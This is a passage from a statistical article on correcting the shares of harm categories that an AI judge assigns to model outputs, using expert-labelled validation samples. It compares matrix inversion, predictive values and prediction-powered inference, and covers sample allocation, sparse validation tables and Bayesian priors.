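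Nouri and colleagues enabled the predictive-value method to benefit from shared error rates too, by estimating sensitivity and specificity from both groups together and combining them with each group's own prevalence in the validation sample. In their simulations with these estimates, the predictive-value method was always more efficient. The size of the advantage varied, however. In their analysis of data on sudden infant death and antibiotics during pregnancy, with separate error rates, the variance of the log odds ratio was 0.051 with inversion and 0.040 with predictive values. The variance was thus 28% larger with inversion, a much smaller difference than Morrissey and Spiegelman's factor of five, so that factor should not serve as a rule of thumb.

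### How much prevalence must shift before inversion is better

Predictive values lose their advantage once prevalence has changed enough since the experts labelled their sample. Meertens and colleagues worked out the bias and variance of both methods for this case, assuming two categories and constant error rates. The predictive-value method misses a fraction 1 − K of any change in prevalence, which is at least 36% if neither sensitivity nor specificity exceeds 90%. More labels reduce the variance of inversion but not this bias, so with a larger sample, inversion becomes the more accurate method at a smaller shift in prevalence.

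Their formulas give the turning point for any judge. The second and third columns of the next table show the increase, in percentage points, at which the two methods have the same mean squared error. The second column applies the formulas to the judge in the running example, with the three harms combined into one category. The third extends the calculation to four categories and assumes that hate rises and benign outputs fall by the same amount.

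| Random labels from the earlier outputs | All harm, starting at 10% | Hate, starting at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

With 400 labels, inversion gives the more accurate estimate only if hate rises from 3% to about 8%. Below that, inversion's estimates are right on average but vary so much that the biased method is usually closer. The second model from the earlier example has 12% hate, well above 8%, so inversion is the more accurate method for it.

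A more accurate judge also lowers the turning point. With 1,000 labels and a starting prevalence of 30%, the formulas give a turning point of 3.9 points if sensitivity and specificity are both 70%, and 1.8 points if both are 90%. A better judge reduces the bias of the predictive-value method, which by itself would raise the turning point, but the variance of inversion falls even faster.

Meertens and colleagues also found cases without any turning point. When a category had a prevalence of 5%, there were only 50 labels, and sensitivity or specificity was close to one half, the predictive-value method had the lower error however much prevalence changed. They still advise against using it for data that arrive over time unless there are new labels for each period. This advice suits a statistical office with a large sample and an accurate classifier, but for a rare harm and a few hundred labels,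 their own formulas show that the method can have the lower error even without new labels.

The size of the shift is unknown because it is what is being estimated, but the raw shares give an indication. If the prevalence of hate rose by 5.1 points, the share of "hate" verdicts would rise by about 3 points. That share has a standard error of 1 point in a random sample of 400, so a 3-point difference between the sample and the new outputs would be hard to attribute to chance. However, the difference could come from a change in either prevalence or the judge's error rates.

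### Prediction-powered inference

Many recent evaluations of language models use prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023 that combines a small set of expert labels with a large set of machine predictions. It takes the raw share and adds the average difference between expert and judge in the labelled sample. To estimate the share of hate, each label counts as 1 if it is "hate" and 0 if it is anything else. The average difference is then p_v − q_v, and the estimate is

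p = q + (p_v − q_v) = p_v + (q − q_v)

This is the same identity with a multiplier of one, so the method leaves the gap unchanged and falls between the other two. The table compares the three methods for hate, again with 400 random labels. The last column shows how much of a real rise in hate each estimate would reflect if the labels came from before the rise.

| Estimate | Treatment of the gap | Standard error (points) | Share of a rise picked up |
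|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ignored | 0.85 | 0% |
| Predictive values | multiplied by V | 0.71 | 31% |
| Prediction-powered inference | unchanged | 0.91 | 59% |
| Matrix inversion | multiplied by M⁻¹ | 2.17 | 100% |

For hate, plain prediction-powered inference is slightly less precise than the expert labels alone, because it uses a multiplier of one for "hate" verdicts, more than twice the best single multiplier of about 0.44. For self-harm, where the judge is more reliable, the method lowers the standard error from 0.70 to 0.57 points.

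A refinement called PPI++ chooses the multiplier that minimises the variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the other methods for two categories and randomly sampled labels. They also construct an estimator that reaches the lowest variance any well-behaved estimator can have in large samples. Let μ(a) be the expected expert label for an output with verdict a. Their estimator replaces each verdict with μ(a), averages over all outputs, and adds the average difference between the expert labels and μ(a) in the labelled sample.

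With two categories, the natural estimate of μ(a) is a predictive value, the proportion of true cases among labelled outputs with verdict a. Within each verdict, the differences between the labels and their average add up to zero, so the last term is zero. The estimate then reduces to the predictive-value estimate, with raw shares that include the labelled outputs, as in Tenenbein's double sampling. The same cancellation occurs with any number of categories if one calculates a separate proportion for each combination of true category and verdict.

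Chen and colleagues prove that, with two categories and large samples, the efficient estimator, maximum likelihood and optimally tuned PPI++ have the same variance. Unless the judge is perfect, plain prediction-powered inference has a larger variance, and inversion has the largest. They checked this in simulations where experts labelled 1, 5 or 10% of 2,000 outputs and the judges' sensitivity and specificity were between 60% and 80%. The confidence intervals from the efficient estimator and PPI++ were typically 35 to 55% narrower than those from plain prediction-powered inference. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the intervals from inversion were about ten times as wide as those from the efficient estimator.

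They then used human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. For three pairs of models with between 414 and 494 votes each, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and a random 10% of the votes served as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the average widths of the 90% intervals for the win rate were:

| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Efficient estimator, PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 |
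| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.35–0.44 |
| Matrix inversion | 0.76–0.96 |

A win rate must lie between 0 and 1, so an interval 0.8 wide tells us almost nothing about it. But the comparison leaves out the estimate from the expert labels alone. With 41 to 49 labels and a win rate near one half, the standard formula gives a 90% interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The judges in this test were weak, with sensitivity and specificity summing to between 1.14 and 1.46, and they seem to have added little or nothing to the expert labels. The efficient method limits how much a poor judge can worsen the estimate, but it can't improve the estimate when the verdicts contain no useful information.

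A single multiplier can lose precision when the judge has more than two verdicts. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that gives ratings of 1, 2 or 3 when the true quality does not rise evenly from one rating to the next. Calculating a separate average for each rating gave narrower intervals than PPI++. Harm categories have no order, so a separate predictive value for each verdict is the natural choice. In the running example, PPI++ with a single multiplier for "hate" verdicts would have a standard error of 0.74 points, compared with 0.71 for the full predictive-value method, because the single multiplier does not account for the hate among the "harassment" verdicts.

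These results all assume that the labelled outputs come from the same distribution as the judged outputs. Chen and colleagues leave changes in prevalence to future work. Lee and colleagues make the same assumption in their main analysis, but they also examine what happens when prevalences differ, as they can when developers collect expensive expert labels once and reuse them for new test data. In the simulation described earlier, prediction-powered inference was also biased. With a true accuracy of 50% and a validation accuracy of 25%, its formula gives 40%, compared with 32% for predictive values. Lee and colleagues choose inversion because it stays unbiased under such shifts, while Chen and colleagues prefer the efficient estimator and PPI++ for their lower variance.

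None of these studies compares the methods on an AI judge's verdicts about harm categories. The tests with many categories use land cover data, and the tests with real AI judges are about which of two answers people prefer. The lack of a direct comparison matters little for random samples, where the ranking of the methods follows from the algebra, but it matters more for older labels, because no calculation can show whether a judge's error rates on hate or harassment stay the same from one model to the next.

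### Which method suits which labels

If the labels come from a random sample of the outputs to be measured, the predictive-value method is the right choice. Its large-sample variance is never higher than that of an estimate from the expert labels alone, and it doesn't assume that the judge's error rates match those on any other data. Inversion would only add noise. PPI++ is an acceptable substitute if an evaluation tool already includes it, although it may lose some precision with several categories.

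If the labels come from an older sample of another model's outputs, predictive values carry over only when prevalences have hardly changed. After a large change, inversion is the better choice, provided that M is the same for both models. But inversion can be very imprecise. With labels for 400 random outputs from the first model, the standard error for the second model's hate rate of 12% would be 5 percentage points. Experts could achieve the same precision by labelling about 42 random outputs from the second model and ignoring the judge. A labelled sample with more hateful outputs would make inversion much more precise, but even if experts can label only a few more outputs, it is often better to take them from the second model.

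The old labels need not go to waste. If M is the same for both models, maximum likelihood can combine them with the new ones by maximising

Σ_a Σ_b n_old(a, b) log M(a, b) + Σ_a Σ_b n_new(a, b) log [M(a, b) p(b)] + Σ_a N(a) log [Σ_b M(a, b) p(b)]

Here n_old and n_new are the counts in the two validation tables, and N(a) is the number of the new model's remaining outputs with verdict a. The old labels are used only to estimate the error rates, while the new random labels also contribute directly to the prevalence estimates. If the error rates estimated from the new labels clearly differ from those estimated from the old labels, it is safer to drop the old labels and use the predictive-value method on the new sample.

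If the labels come from test cases that people wrote or selected to represent each category, only inversion can work. The people who built the test chose how many cases of each category to include, so its predictive values and true shares are unrelated to those in real use. Inversion does not depend on that mix, but it requires the judge to make the same errors on test cases as on real outputs, and test cases are often more clear-cut.

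Suppose the judge recognises 80% of the constructed hate cases, labels 15% as harassment and misses 5%, while its other error rates match those on real outputs. Applying the inverse of this matrix to the running example's raw shares gives 1.9% hate and 6.0% harassment, but the true shares are 3% and 5%. The raw shares, 3.95% and 5.70%, are closer to the true ones in both categories. A developer should therefore have experts label a random sample of real outputs before relying on constructed cases. If the experts' shares differ from the corrected ones by more than chance can explain, the predictive-value method using the random sample is the better basis for the published figures.

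## Drawing the validation sample

To choose outputs for the experts to label, developers can draw them at random, draw a fixed number with each judge verdict, or collect a fixed number from each true category. The table shows what a sample of 400 labeled outputs would contain with each method in the running example, and which matrix developers can calculate from the counts.

| Design | Labels on benign, harassment, hate and self-harm | M | V |
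|---|---|---|---|
| Random outputs | about 351, 23, 16 and 10 by verdict; 360, 20, 12 and 8 by truth | directly | directly |
| Fixed number per verdict | 100 with each verdict | after reweighting | directly |
| Fixed number per true category | 100 from each category | directly | only if the prevalences are known |

A proportion is unbiased if the labelled outputs in its denominator are drawn at random from their group. In a sample drawn by verdict, the outputs with the verdict "hate" are a random selection of all such outputs, so the proportion that is truly hate estimates an entry of V. The sample does not give M directly, because among truly hateful outputs it over-represents those with rare verdicts. For maps, Czaplewski and Catts likewise match the predictive-value method to reference plots drawn by map class and inversion to plots drawn by true class, and they note that the wrong pairing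 can bias the estimates.

Drawing the sample by verdict is easy because the judge already labels every output. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) checked AI judges of scientific formulas this way, drawing equal numbers of items from each level of the judge's scores. The experts' sheets did not show the judge's label, so it could not influence them. The paper also warns that its agreement figures describe the validation sample, not the raw output. With 100 outputs per verdict, the judge in the example would agree with the experts on 65% of the sample, although it classifies 92.8% of all outputs correctly.

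### Recovering M from a sample drawn by verdict

To recover M, one gives each labelled output with verdict a the weight q(a) / n(a), where n(a) is the number of labels on that verdict. The weight is the share of all outputs that the labelled one represents. One then adds up the weights in each cell and divides each column by its total. For the hate column, with average counts from 100 labels per verdict:

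| Judge verdict | Truly hateful outputs | Weight of each | Weighted share | Entry of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.34 | 0.8785% | 0.30% | 0.10 |
| Harassment | 15.79 | 0.0570% | 0.90% | 0.30 |
| Hate | 45.57 | 0.0395% | 1.80% | 0.60 |
| Self-harm | 0 | 0.0250% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 61.70 | | 3.00% | 1 |

Without the weights, the benign column is the most distorted, and the judge appears to label only 52% of benign outputs correctly instead of 96%. Inverting the unweighted matrix gives 170% benign, −35% harassment, −5% hate and −30% self-harm. These figures are clearly impossible, but constrained least squares turns them into 100% benign and no harm, which a developer might believe.

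A milder imbalance is harder to notice. If developers sample the three harmful verdicts at twice the rate of benign ones and forget the weights, inversion gives 94.8% benign, 1.9% harassment, 2.5% hate and 0.8% self-harm. None of these shares is negative, but the three harmful ones total 5.2%, about half the true 10%.

M is not needed to correct the counts for the outputs from which the sample came. The weights make the sample's verdict shares equal to q and its true shares equal to Vq, so inverting the recovered matrix gives exactly the predictive-value estimate. The recovered M is useful for other collections, such as the outputs of a second model on which the judge has the same error rates. The weights also stay valid if developers later change the judge's prompt and rerun it on the labelled outputs, because each weight depends on the verdict used for the draw and not on the new one.

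Pinterest uses the same principle with a separate probability for each item. According to Dobi and colleagues, its system is more likely to sample content with many views and a high risk score, then divides each sampled item's contribution to the estimate by its sampling probability. A small constant keeps the probability above zero even for items without a score. Pinterest also uses this design to select items for checking its language model's error rates, because a convenience sample would misstate those rates if errors were more common on risky or widely viewed content.

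Its dashboards report an effective sample size, which falls as the weights become more unequal. This measure does not suit a sample drawn by verdict. The usual formula divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, which makes 100 labels per verdict equivalent to 129 random ones. But for hate, they give a more precise estimate than 400 random labels, because the sample deliberately concentrates on verdicts where the truth is uncertain.

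### Collecting a fixed number from each true category

Sampling by true category requires knowing each item's true category before drawing the sample. Czaplewski and Catts mention that this is possible with existing survey plots whose true class is already known. For AI outputs, the equivalent is a set of constructed test cases whose categories their writers chose.

Choosing the mix of categories deliberately does not harm inversion. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the share of positive cases in the labelled set from 30% to 70%, while keeping the test set at about 51%. The average bias of the two-category formula stayed below 0.7 percentage points. The paper's own method, which calibrates the judge's scores, was biased by up to 14 points. But the test varied only the share of positive cases, so it does not show whether the invariance assumption holds for constructed cases, which are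 often more clear-cut than real outputs.

The alternative is to screen real outputs until each category has enough cases. If experts screen randomly chosen outputs, they have to read about 1,700 to find 51 that contain hate. The share of hate among those 1,700 has a standard error of 0.41 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points at best for inversion with 400 labels.

Filtering outputs before labelling them saves labels but can distort M. Suppose half of the hateful outputs contain slurs, and the judge labels 80% of these and 40% of the rest as "hate". A keyword filter that finds only outputs with slurs would raise the apparent rate of correct "hate" verdicts from 60% to 80%. Keeping only the outputs that the judge labelled "hate" would raise it to 100%. Filtering leaves M undistorted only if, within each true category, passing the filter is independent of the judge's verdict. Otherwise,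 developers also need to sample the outputs that the filter rejected and weight both samples.

### The best allocation for one category

Tenenbein's double sampling draws the outputs for the experts at random. In 1992, Haitovsky and Rapp proposed sampling at a different rate from each class assigned by the fallible method. They showed that this can make the estimates substantially more precise, usually at no extra cost or difficulty. Their main application was quality control, where an inspector classifies products quickly and a thorough test, which may destroy the product, determines the correct class.

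The best rates follow from the variance. If the judge has labelled a very large number of outputs, the variance under either method has the form

Var = Σ c² / n

with one term for each group that receives its own number of labels n. Moving one label out of a group raises its term by about c²/n², and adding one to another group lowers that term by the same expression. The variance is smallest when c²/n² is equal in all groups, because no move can then improve it. Each group's number of labels must therefore be proportional to its c:

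n(group) = total labels × c(group) / Σ c

and the smallest variance is (Σ c)² divided by the total number of labels. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman.

Under the predictive-value method, the groups are verdicts, and for category b

c(a) = q(a) × √(V(b, a) [1 − V(b, a)])

Under inversion, the groups are true categories. Let w(a) be the entries in row b of M⁻¹. For true category k,

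c(k) = p(k) × √(Σ_a M(a, k) w(a)² − [Σ_a M(a, k) w(a)]²)

The term in square brackets is one when k is the category being estimated and zero otherwise. For hate and 400 labels, this gives:

| Group | c, predictive values | Labels by verdict | c, inversion | Labels by true category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.051 | 223 | 0.220 | 272 |
| Harassment | 0.021 | 91 | 0.063 | 77 |
| Hate | 0.020 | 86 | 0.041 | 51 |
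| Self-harm | 0 | 0 | nearly 0 | 0 |

The standard errors for hate, in percentage points, are:

| Allocation | Predictive values | Inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Random outputs | 0.71 | 2.2 |
| 100 per group | 0.59 | 2.3 |
| Best for hate | 0.46 | 1.6 |

Outputs with the verdict "benign" take the largest share in both allocations, although the category of interest is hate. Any one of them is almost certainly not hateful, and the standard deviation of the true label (hateful or not) is 8.5 times as large among hate verdicts. But there are 22 times as many benign verdicts, and a small error in the estimated proportion of missed hate applies to all of them, so they need 2.6 times as many labels as hate verdicts. With 100 labels on benign verdicts, a single hateful output among them would raise the estimate by 0.88 points.

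Under inversion, the hate column's standard deviation is 5.6 times the benign column's, but benign outputs are 30 times as common as hate outputs, so the benign column needs 5.3 times as many labels. Allocating 100 labels to each true category does slightly worse than a random sample because 200 labels go to hate and self-harm, leaving too few for the benign outputs that produce most of the uncertainty. Both optimal allocations still use fewer benign outputs than a random sample contains.

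### Choosing the numbers before the labels exist

The formulas contain V or M, which nobody knows before the experts have started. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares equal, proportional and Neyman allocation for checking language models' answers, and for this reason calls Neyman allocation an oracle that developers cannot use directly.

A rough guess is enough in the example. The true proportion of hate among benign verdicts is 0.34%. If developers guess 0.1%, they label 163 benign verdicts instead of 223, and the standard error rises only from 0.46 to 0.48 points. A guess of 1% raises it even less. Developers can take such guesses from earlier evaluations of the same judge, even ones whose predictive values are too old for a correction, because a wrong guess reduces precision but doesn't cause bias.

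Allocating labels by the judge's own confidence is riskier. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. All 1,000 answers from each system had human labels, so the researchers could reveal 250 at a time and compare the estimate with the full count. They sorted the answers into ten groups by automatic score and gave more labels to groups where the scores implied more uncertainty. Compared with allocating labels in proportion to group size, this reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by up to 49.5%, but increased it by 71.7% in the worst case.

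In that worst case, the scores in the top group were close to one, so the rule cut the group's labels from 25 to five, even though people had accepted only 77% of its answers. A judge that is confident but wrong about benign outputs would cause the same failure in a harm count. When Liu and colleagues artificially made the scores more confident, the error rose in 26 of 27 configurations. They recommend starting by allocating labels in proportion to group size. This is safer, but for groups defined by verdict it is only about as precise as post-stratifying a random sample (0.71 points for hate). *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) derives a rule that gives more labels to groups where the model's errors vary more, and finds that sampling by group consistently improves precision when the errors follow a pattern. Errors in harm verdicts do follow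 a pattern, because the judge is far less reliable on "hate" than on "benign".

Another way is to label a small pilot sample and use it to decide how many more items to label under each verdict. This works poorly for benign verdicts, because a pilot of 25 of them would contain no hate 92% of the time. A developer who then took the rate of hate among benign verdicts to be zero would label no more of them.

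Pilots can also introduce bias, as Liu and colleagues point out, because the pilot labels influence both the final estimate and how many labels each verdict category gets later. If a pilot finds too little hate among benign verdicts, the plan assigns few labels there and the estimate stays low. If it finds too much, the plan assigns many labels, which correct the excess. Underestimates therefore go uncorrected more often than overestimates. Liu and colleagues reduced the pilot's influence by moving the pilot-based allocation towards one based on scores alone. This lowered the mean squared error for 17 of the 19 systems, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94% of the time. In tests on human preferences, the same procedure beat the score-based allocation in just one of eight configurations. One can avoid the bias by estimating V once from the pilot labels and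 once from the later labels, then averaging the two estimates with weights fixed in advance.

Lee and colleagues use a pilot for two-category inversion, where the labels are divided by true category. It consists of about ten examples of each category, and every pilot label counts towards the total. If κ is the false positive rate divided by the rate of missed cases, the allocation is

negative examples / positive examples ≈ (1 / raw share − 1) × √κ

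The formula is an approximation for judges with sensitivity and specificity close to one. In simulations with 200 labels, it gave shorter confidence intervals than an equal split.

For the total share of harm in the running example, κ is 0.04 / 0.145 = 0.28 and the raw share is 12.15%, so 400 labels divide into 317 benign and 83 harmful outputs. The standard error is 1.30 points, compared with 1.56 for an equal split. A random sample of 400 gives 1.33 points and doesn't require finding 83 harmful outputs first. The gain over an equal split is therefore a poor measure of the formula's value for a rare harm, since an equal split is a bad choice there anyway. The formula is most useful when there is a large stock of constructed cases that resemble real outputs.

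### When several categories matter

The best allocation for estimating the share of hate assigns no labels to outputs with the verdict "self-harm", so it cannot correct the share of self-harm. Its estimate for hate is also only reliable if the judge never gives that verdict to hateful outputs. Setting a minimum number of labels per verdict solves both problems with little loss of precision. If 20 of the 400 labels go to self-harm verdicts, the standard error for hate rises from 0.46 to 0.47 points, and the standard error for self-harm is 0.49 points, the same as with a random sample.

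To treat the categories together, one can minimise a weighted sum of their variances. With weights u(b), the number of labels on verdict a is proportional to

q(a) × √(Σ_b u(b) V(b, a) [1 − V(b, a)])

Equal weights favour large categories because their standard errors are largest in percentage points. Setting u(b) to 1/p(b)² measures each error relative to its category's size. A stricter aim is to minimise the largest relative error among the three harms, which requires a numerical search. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points for predictive values and 400 labels, calculated with the true V.

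| Allocation | Labels by verdict | Benign | Harassment | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 351, 23, 16, 10 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Equal | 100 each | 1.17 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Smallest sum of variances | 253, 70, 50, 27 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Smallest worst relative error | 280, 34, 32, 54 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.39 |

The most obvious design, sampling equal numbers of items per verdict, improves on a random sample only for hate. It makes the self-harm estimate worse because the judge calls a fifth of all self-harm items benign, and this design cuts the number of labeled items with that verdict from 351 to 100. The last two allocations improve on a random sample in every category.

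Minimising the sum of variances is a good default for a published table, because the standard error for hate is only 0.03 points higher than under the allocation that is best for hate alone. The allocation in the last row suits a table in which the rarest harm matters as much as the others. It lowers the standard error to 19.5% of the true share for both hate and self-harm, from 24% and 25% respectively with a random sample.

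The minimum number of labels per verdict depends on what they will be used for. Liu and colleagues require two in each group, the minimum needed to calculate a variance. Two are far too few to estimate a confusion rate, so 20 to 30 is more sensible for a harm verdict, even though some cells of the matrix will stay empty.

### How many labels to collect

The best-known recommendation, from Czaplewski and Catts, is to use 500 to 1,000 reference plots, based on diminishing returns from larger samples. In their simulations of the predictive-value method, the standard error was about 45% larger with 100 plots than with 200, and 10% larger with 500 than with 600. Above 1,000 plots, each additional 100 reduced it by less than 5%.

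The recommendation assumes a simple random sample, uniform plots and error rates that are constant across the whole area. If error rates differ between regions, interpreters or image dates, Czaplewski and Catts advise 500 to 1,000 plots for each one. An AI evaluation that reports results separately for several languages could therefore need several thousand labels. Czaplewski and Catts also found that rare or inaccurately classified categories need larger samples than the others.

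It is better to choose the sample size from the precision required than to stop when returns diminish, because the estimate may still be too imprecise to be useful. In the running example, 500 random labels give hate a standard error of 0.64 points, and 1,000 give 0.45, which is still 15% of the true share. A standard error of 0.3 points, a tenth of the share of hate, takes about 2,260 random labels. It takes about 1,080 labels with the allocation that minimises the sum of variances, and about 930 with the best allocation for hate.

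Lee and colleagues give a much lower figure for inversion with two categories. About 200 labels, split equally, are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide if the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the raw share is 30%, and the number of judged outputs is unlimited. The corrected share is then zero, so the lower half of the interval falls below zero and their method cuts it off. At a raw share of 50%, their variance formula implies about 880 labels for the same width. For more than two categories, they say only that each one needs enough examples, and suggest merging rare categories if necessary.

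## Handling sparse cells in the validation table

A taxonomy with K categories has K(K − 1) free error rates, which is 12 for the four categories in the running example and 156 for 13 categories. Even with four categories, a random sample of 400 outputs contains about 12 cases of hate, from which we must estimate how often the judge mistakes hate for each of the other three categories. Only six of the 16 cells in such a sample have an expected count of five or more.

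With 13 categories, most cells in the table are empty. If 12 harms are equally common and together make up 10% of outputs, a random sample of 400 labeled outputs contains about three cases of each. The chance that the sample misses at least one harm is about 35%, and it rises if some harms are rarer than others.

### Empty columns and empty rows

A category that makes up 0.3% of outputs is absent from 30% of random samples of 400. When it is absent, there is no data for estimating one column of M, which matrix inversion requires. If developers drop the category and fit the remaining columns by least squares, the fit counts its outputs under the other categories. In the running example, a fit without the self-harm column would count about 42% of self-harm as benign, 32% as hate and 26% as harassment, although the judge never confuses self-harm with hate or harassment.

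The predictive-value method fails without warning when a category is missing from the labelled sample. Every predictive value for that category is zero, so the estimate is exactly zero, and so is its standard error under the usual formula. The method is still right on average across samples, because those that do contain the category overestimate its rate, at about 0.43% instead of 0.3%. But a developer has only one sample and could publish "0%" for a harm that occurs 30 times in 10,000 outputs.

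The opposite gap occurs when no labelled output received a particular verdict. A verdict with a raw share of 0.5% is missing from 13% of random samples of 400. Its predictive values are then undefined, because each is zero divided by zero. Inversion also fails, because M has a row of zeros.

Experts can easily fill an empty row by labeling 20 or 30 outputs to which the judge gave the missing verdict, but an empty column is much harder to fill because nobody knows which outputs belong to the missing category.

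### Benign outputs with a rare harm verdict

For a rare harm, the cell that matters most is often the one for benign outputs that the judge labels as that harm. Suppose a harm makes up 0.3% of outputs and the judge correctly labels 80% of them. The judge also gives this label to 0.2% of benign outputs, which make up 90% of the total, and never to outputs with other harms. The raw share of outputs with this label is then 0.24% + 0.18% = 0.42%.

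A random sample of 400 contains about 360 benign outputs. There is a 49% chance (0.998³⁶⁰) that none of them gets the rare verdict. The table shows the estimate that inversion gives for each possible count of these verdicts, assuming the 80% is known exactly.

| Benign outputs with the rare verdict | Probability | Estimated error rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 0 | 0.53% |
| 1 | 35% | 0.28% | 0.21% |
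| 2 | 13% | 0.56% | −0.10% |
| 3 or more | 4% | 0.83% or more | −0.41% or less |

In about half of all samples, the correction removes none of the false verdicts and overstates the harm's share by 75%. Each additional case lowers the estimate by 0.31 percentage points, which is more than the true share. Although the estimates average 0.3%, none of them is close to that figure.

The predictive-value method with labels drawn by verdict does better here. If experts label 50 outputs with the rare verdict and find about 57% of the verdicts correct, the 0.42% becomes 0.24%, with a standard error of 0.03 points. The judge missed the remaining cases, 0.06% of all outputs, by calling them benign. If experts label 300 outputs with benign verdicts, about four times out of five they would find none of the missed cases, and the estimate would stay near 0.24%, which is slightly too low. Finding one would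 add about 0.29 points and make the estimate much too high.

### Pseudo-counts

Adding a small number to every cell before calculating the error rates removes the zeros. In Bayesian statistics this follows from a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over lists of shares that sum to one. Its density for column b is proportional to the product of M(a, b)^(α(a) − 1) over all verdicts a. The probability of the observed counts is proportional to the product of M(a, b)^n(a, b). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so each α(a) acts like α(a) extra cases, and the average of the resulting distribution is

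M(a, b) = [n(a, b) + α(a)] / [n_b + Σ α]

where n_b is the number of labelled outputs in category b. The uniform prior adds one case to each cell. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known, adds half a case.

These additions are too large for a rare harm. Half a case in one cell of the benign column is 0.5 / 362 = 0.14% of benign outputs, which moves about 0.12% of all outputs into that verdict. In the example above, the corrected share after a zero count falls from 0.53% to 0.37%, which is closer to the truth. But the half case also lowers the estimate in every other sample, so the average falls from 0.30% to 0.15%. With 12 harm verdicts, adding half a case to each implies false verdicts on 1.5% of all outputs even when the validation table contains none, and adding a whole case to each implies 2.9%.

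Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates*, give an example in which a small sample leads to an impossible count. A classifier finds 10 webshops among 100 companies. Based on ten labelled companies, the classifier appears to miss 20% of webshops and wrongly flag 40% of other companies, so inversion gives −75 webshops. To correct this, they draw many possible error matrices from the distribution above and discard every draw that implies a negative count. With the Jeffreys prior, the remaining draws average 5 webshops.

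They also tested the method by estimating the total turnover of webshops from the tax returns of 18,939 companies. The classifier had simulated error rates of 5% in both directions. With 50 labels, the uniform and Jeffreys priors alone raised the mean squared error to 1.6 and 1.8 times that of plain inversion. Discarding impossible draws brought the error back to about that of plain inversion, but making no correction was still about 10% better. With 2,000 labels, the priors made almost no difference, and every correction reduced the error to about 13% of the uncorrected figure.

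Pseudo-counts work better if they reflect what developers already know. Suppose the judge gave the rare verdict to 2 of 1,000 benign outputs from an earlier model, and the developers give this evidence the weight of 100 outputs. They then add 0.2 cases to the rare verdict's cell in the benign column and divide the other 99.8 among the column's remaining cells. If the judge's rate has not changed, the corrected share still averages 0.3% and its standard error falls from 0.27 to 0.21 percentage points, but the pseudo-counts introduce a bias if the rate has changed.

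### Accuracies and one common preference

Adding pseudo-counts adjusts each column separately. A model developed for verbal autopsy instead uses errors in one column to estimate those in another. In a verbal autopsy, used in countries where few deaths lead to a medical autopsy, interviewers ask relatives about the symptoms and an algorithm assigns a cause of death. The algorithm's errors distort the share of each cause, just as a judge's errors distort harm shares. In *Correcting for Verbal Autopsy Misclassification Bias in Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates* (2023), the algorithm InSilicoVA correctly classified 44% of child deaths from malaria and attributed another 23% to pneumonia.

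Pramanik, Zeger and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices*, describe such errors with two sets of numbers. Each true category b has an intrinsic accuracy A(b), the probability that the algorithm recognises it from its distinctive features. When the algorithm does not recognise a case, it picks a verdict according to a preference r(a), which is the same for every true category. The preferences sum to one. An unrecognised case can still get the right verdict by luck, so

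M(b, b) = A(b) + [1 − A(b)] r(b)

M(a, b) = [1 − A(b)] r(a), for every wrong verdict a

This requires K accuracies and K − 1 free preferences, or 2K − 1 parameters in total. Four categories need 7 instead of 12, and 13 categories need 25 instead of 156.

The model makes a claim that developers can check directly. For any two wrong verdicts a and c,

M(a, b) / M(c, b) = r(a) / r(c)

because the factor 1 − A(b) cancels. The odds between two wrong verdicts are therefore the same for every true category other than a and c. Pramanik and colleagues prove the converse too: if these odds are constant, some set of accuracies and preferences reproduces the whole matrix. Constant ratios multiply consistently (the odds of a against c times the odds of c against d equal the odds of a against d), so one number per verdict can express them all, and rescaling those numbers to sum to one gives the preferences.

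The converse holds only with at least four categories, because with three, each pair of wrong verdicts occurs together in only one column. Each category's rate of correct verdicts must also be at least as high as the preference for that verdict; otherwise that category's accuracy would be negative.

### Shrinking towards the simple model

Real error rates rarely follow such a simple rule exactly, so Pramanik and colleagues use the rule as a prior. They split each column into the rate of correct verdicts, M(b, b), and the shares of the errors that go to each wrong verdict, e(a, b). Under the simple model, these shares are e₀(a, b) = r(a) / [1 − r(b)]. With M₀ as the simple model's matrix, the priors are

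M(b, b) ~ Beta(0.5 + 2ω M₀(b, b), 0.5 + 2ω [1 − M₀(b, b)])

e(·, b) ~ Dirichlet(0.5 + (K − 1) ω e₀(·, b))

The Beta distribution is the Dirichlet distribution for two outcomes. ω is the number of imaginary cases per cell that support the simple model. If ω is very large, the matrix follows the simple model exactly. If ω is zero, only the half cases of the Jeffreys prior remain. The method estimates ω from the data, with a prior that favours very small and very large values.

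In the running example, 400 random labels contain about eight errors on harassment. With ω = 5, the prior for how those errors divide has the weight of 16.5 cases, about twice that of the eight observed errors. With 800 observed errors, the prior would hardly matter.

The same idea extends to several populations. Each country gets its own matrix, with priors centred on the common one:

M_s(b, b) ~ Beta(0.5 + 2ω_S M(b, b), 0.5 + 2ω_S [1 − M(b, b)])

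e_s(·, b) ~ Dirichlet(0.5 + (K − 1) ω_R e(·, b))

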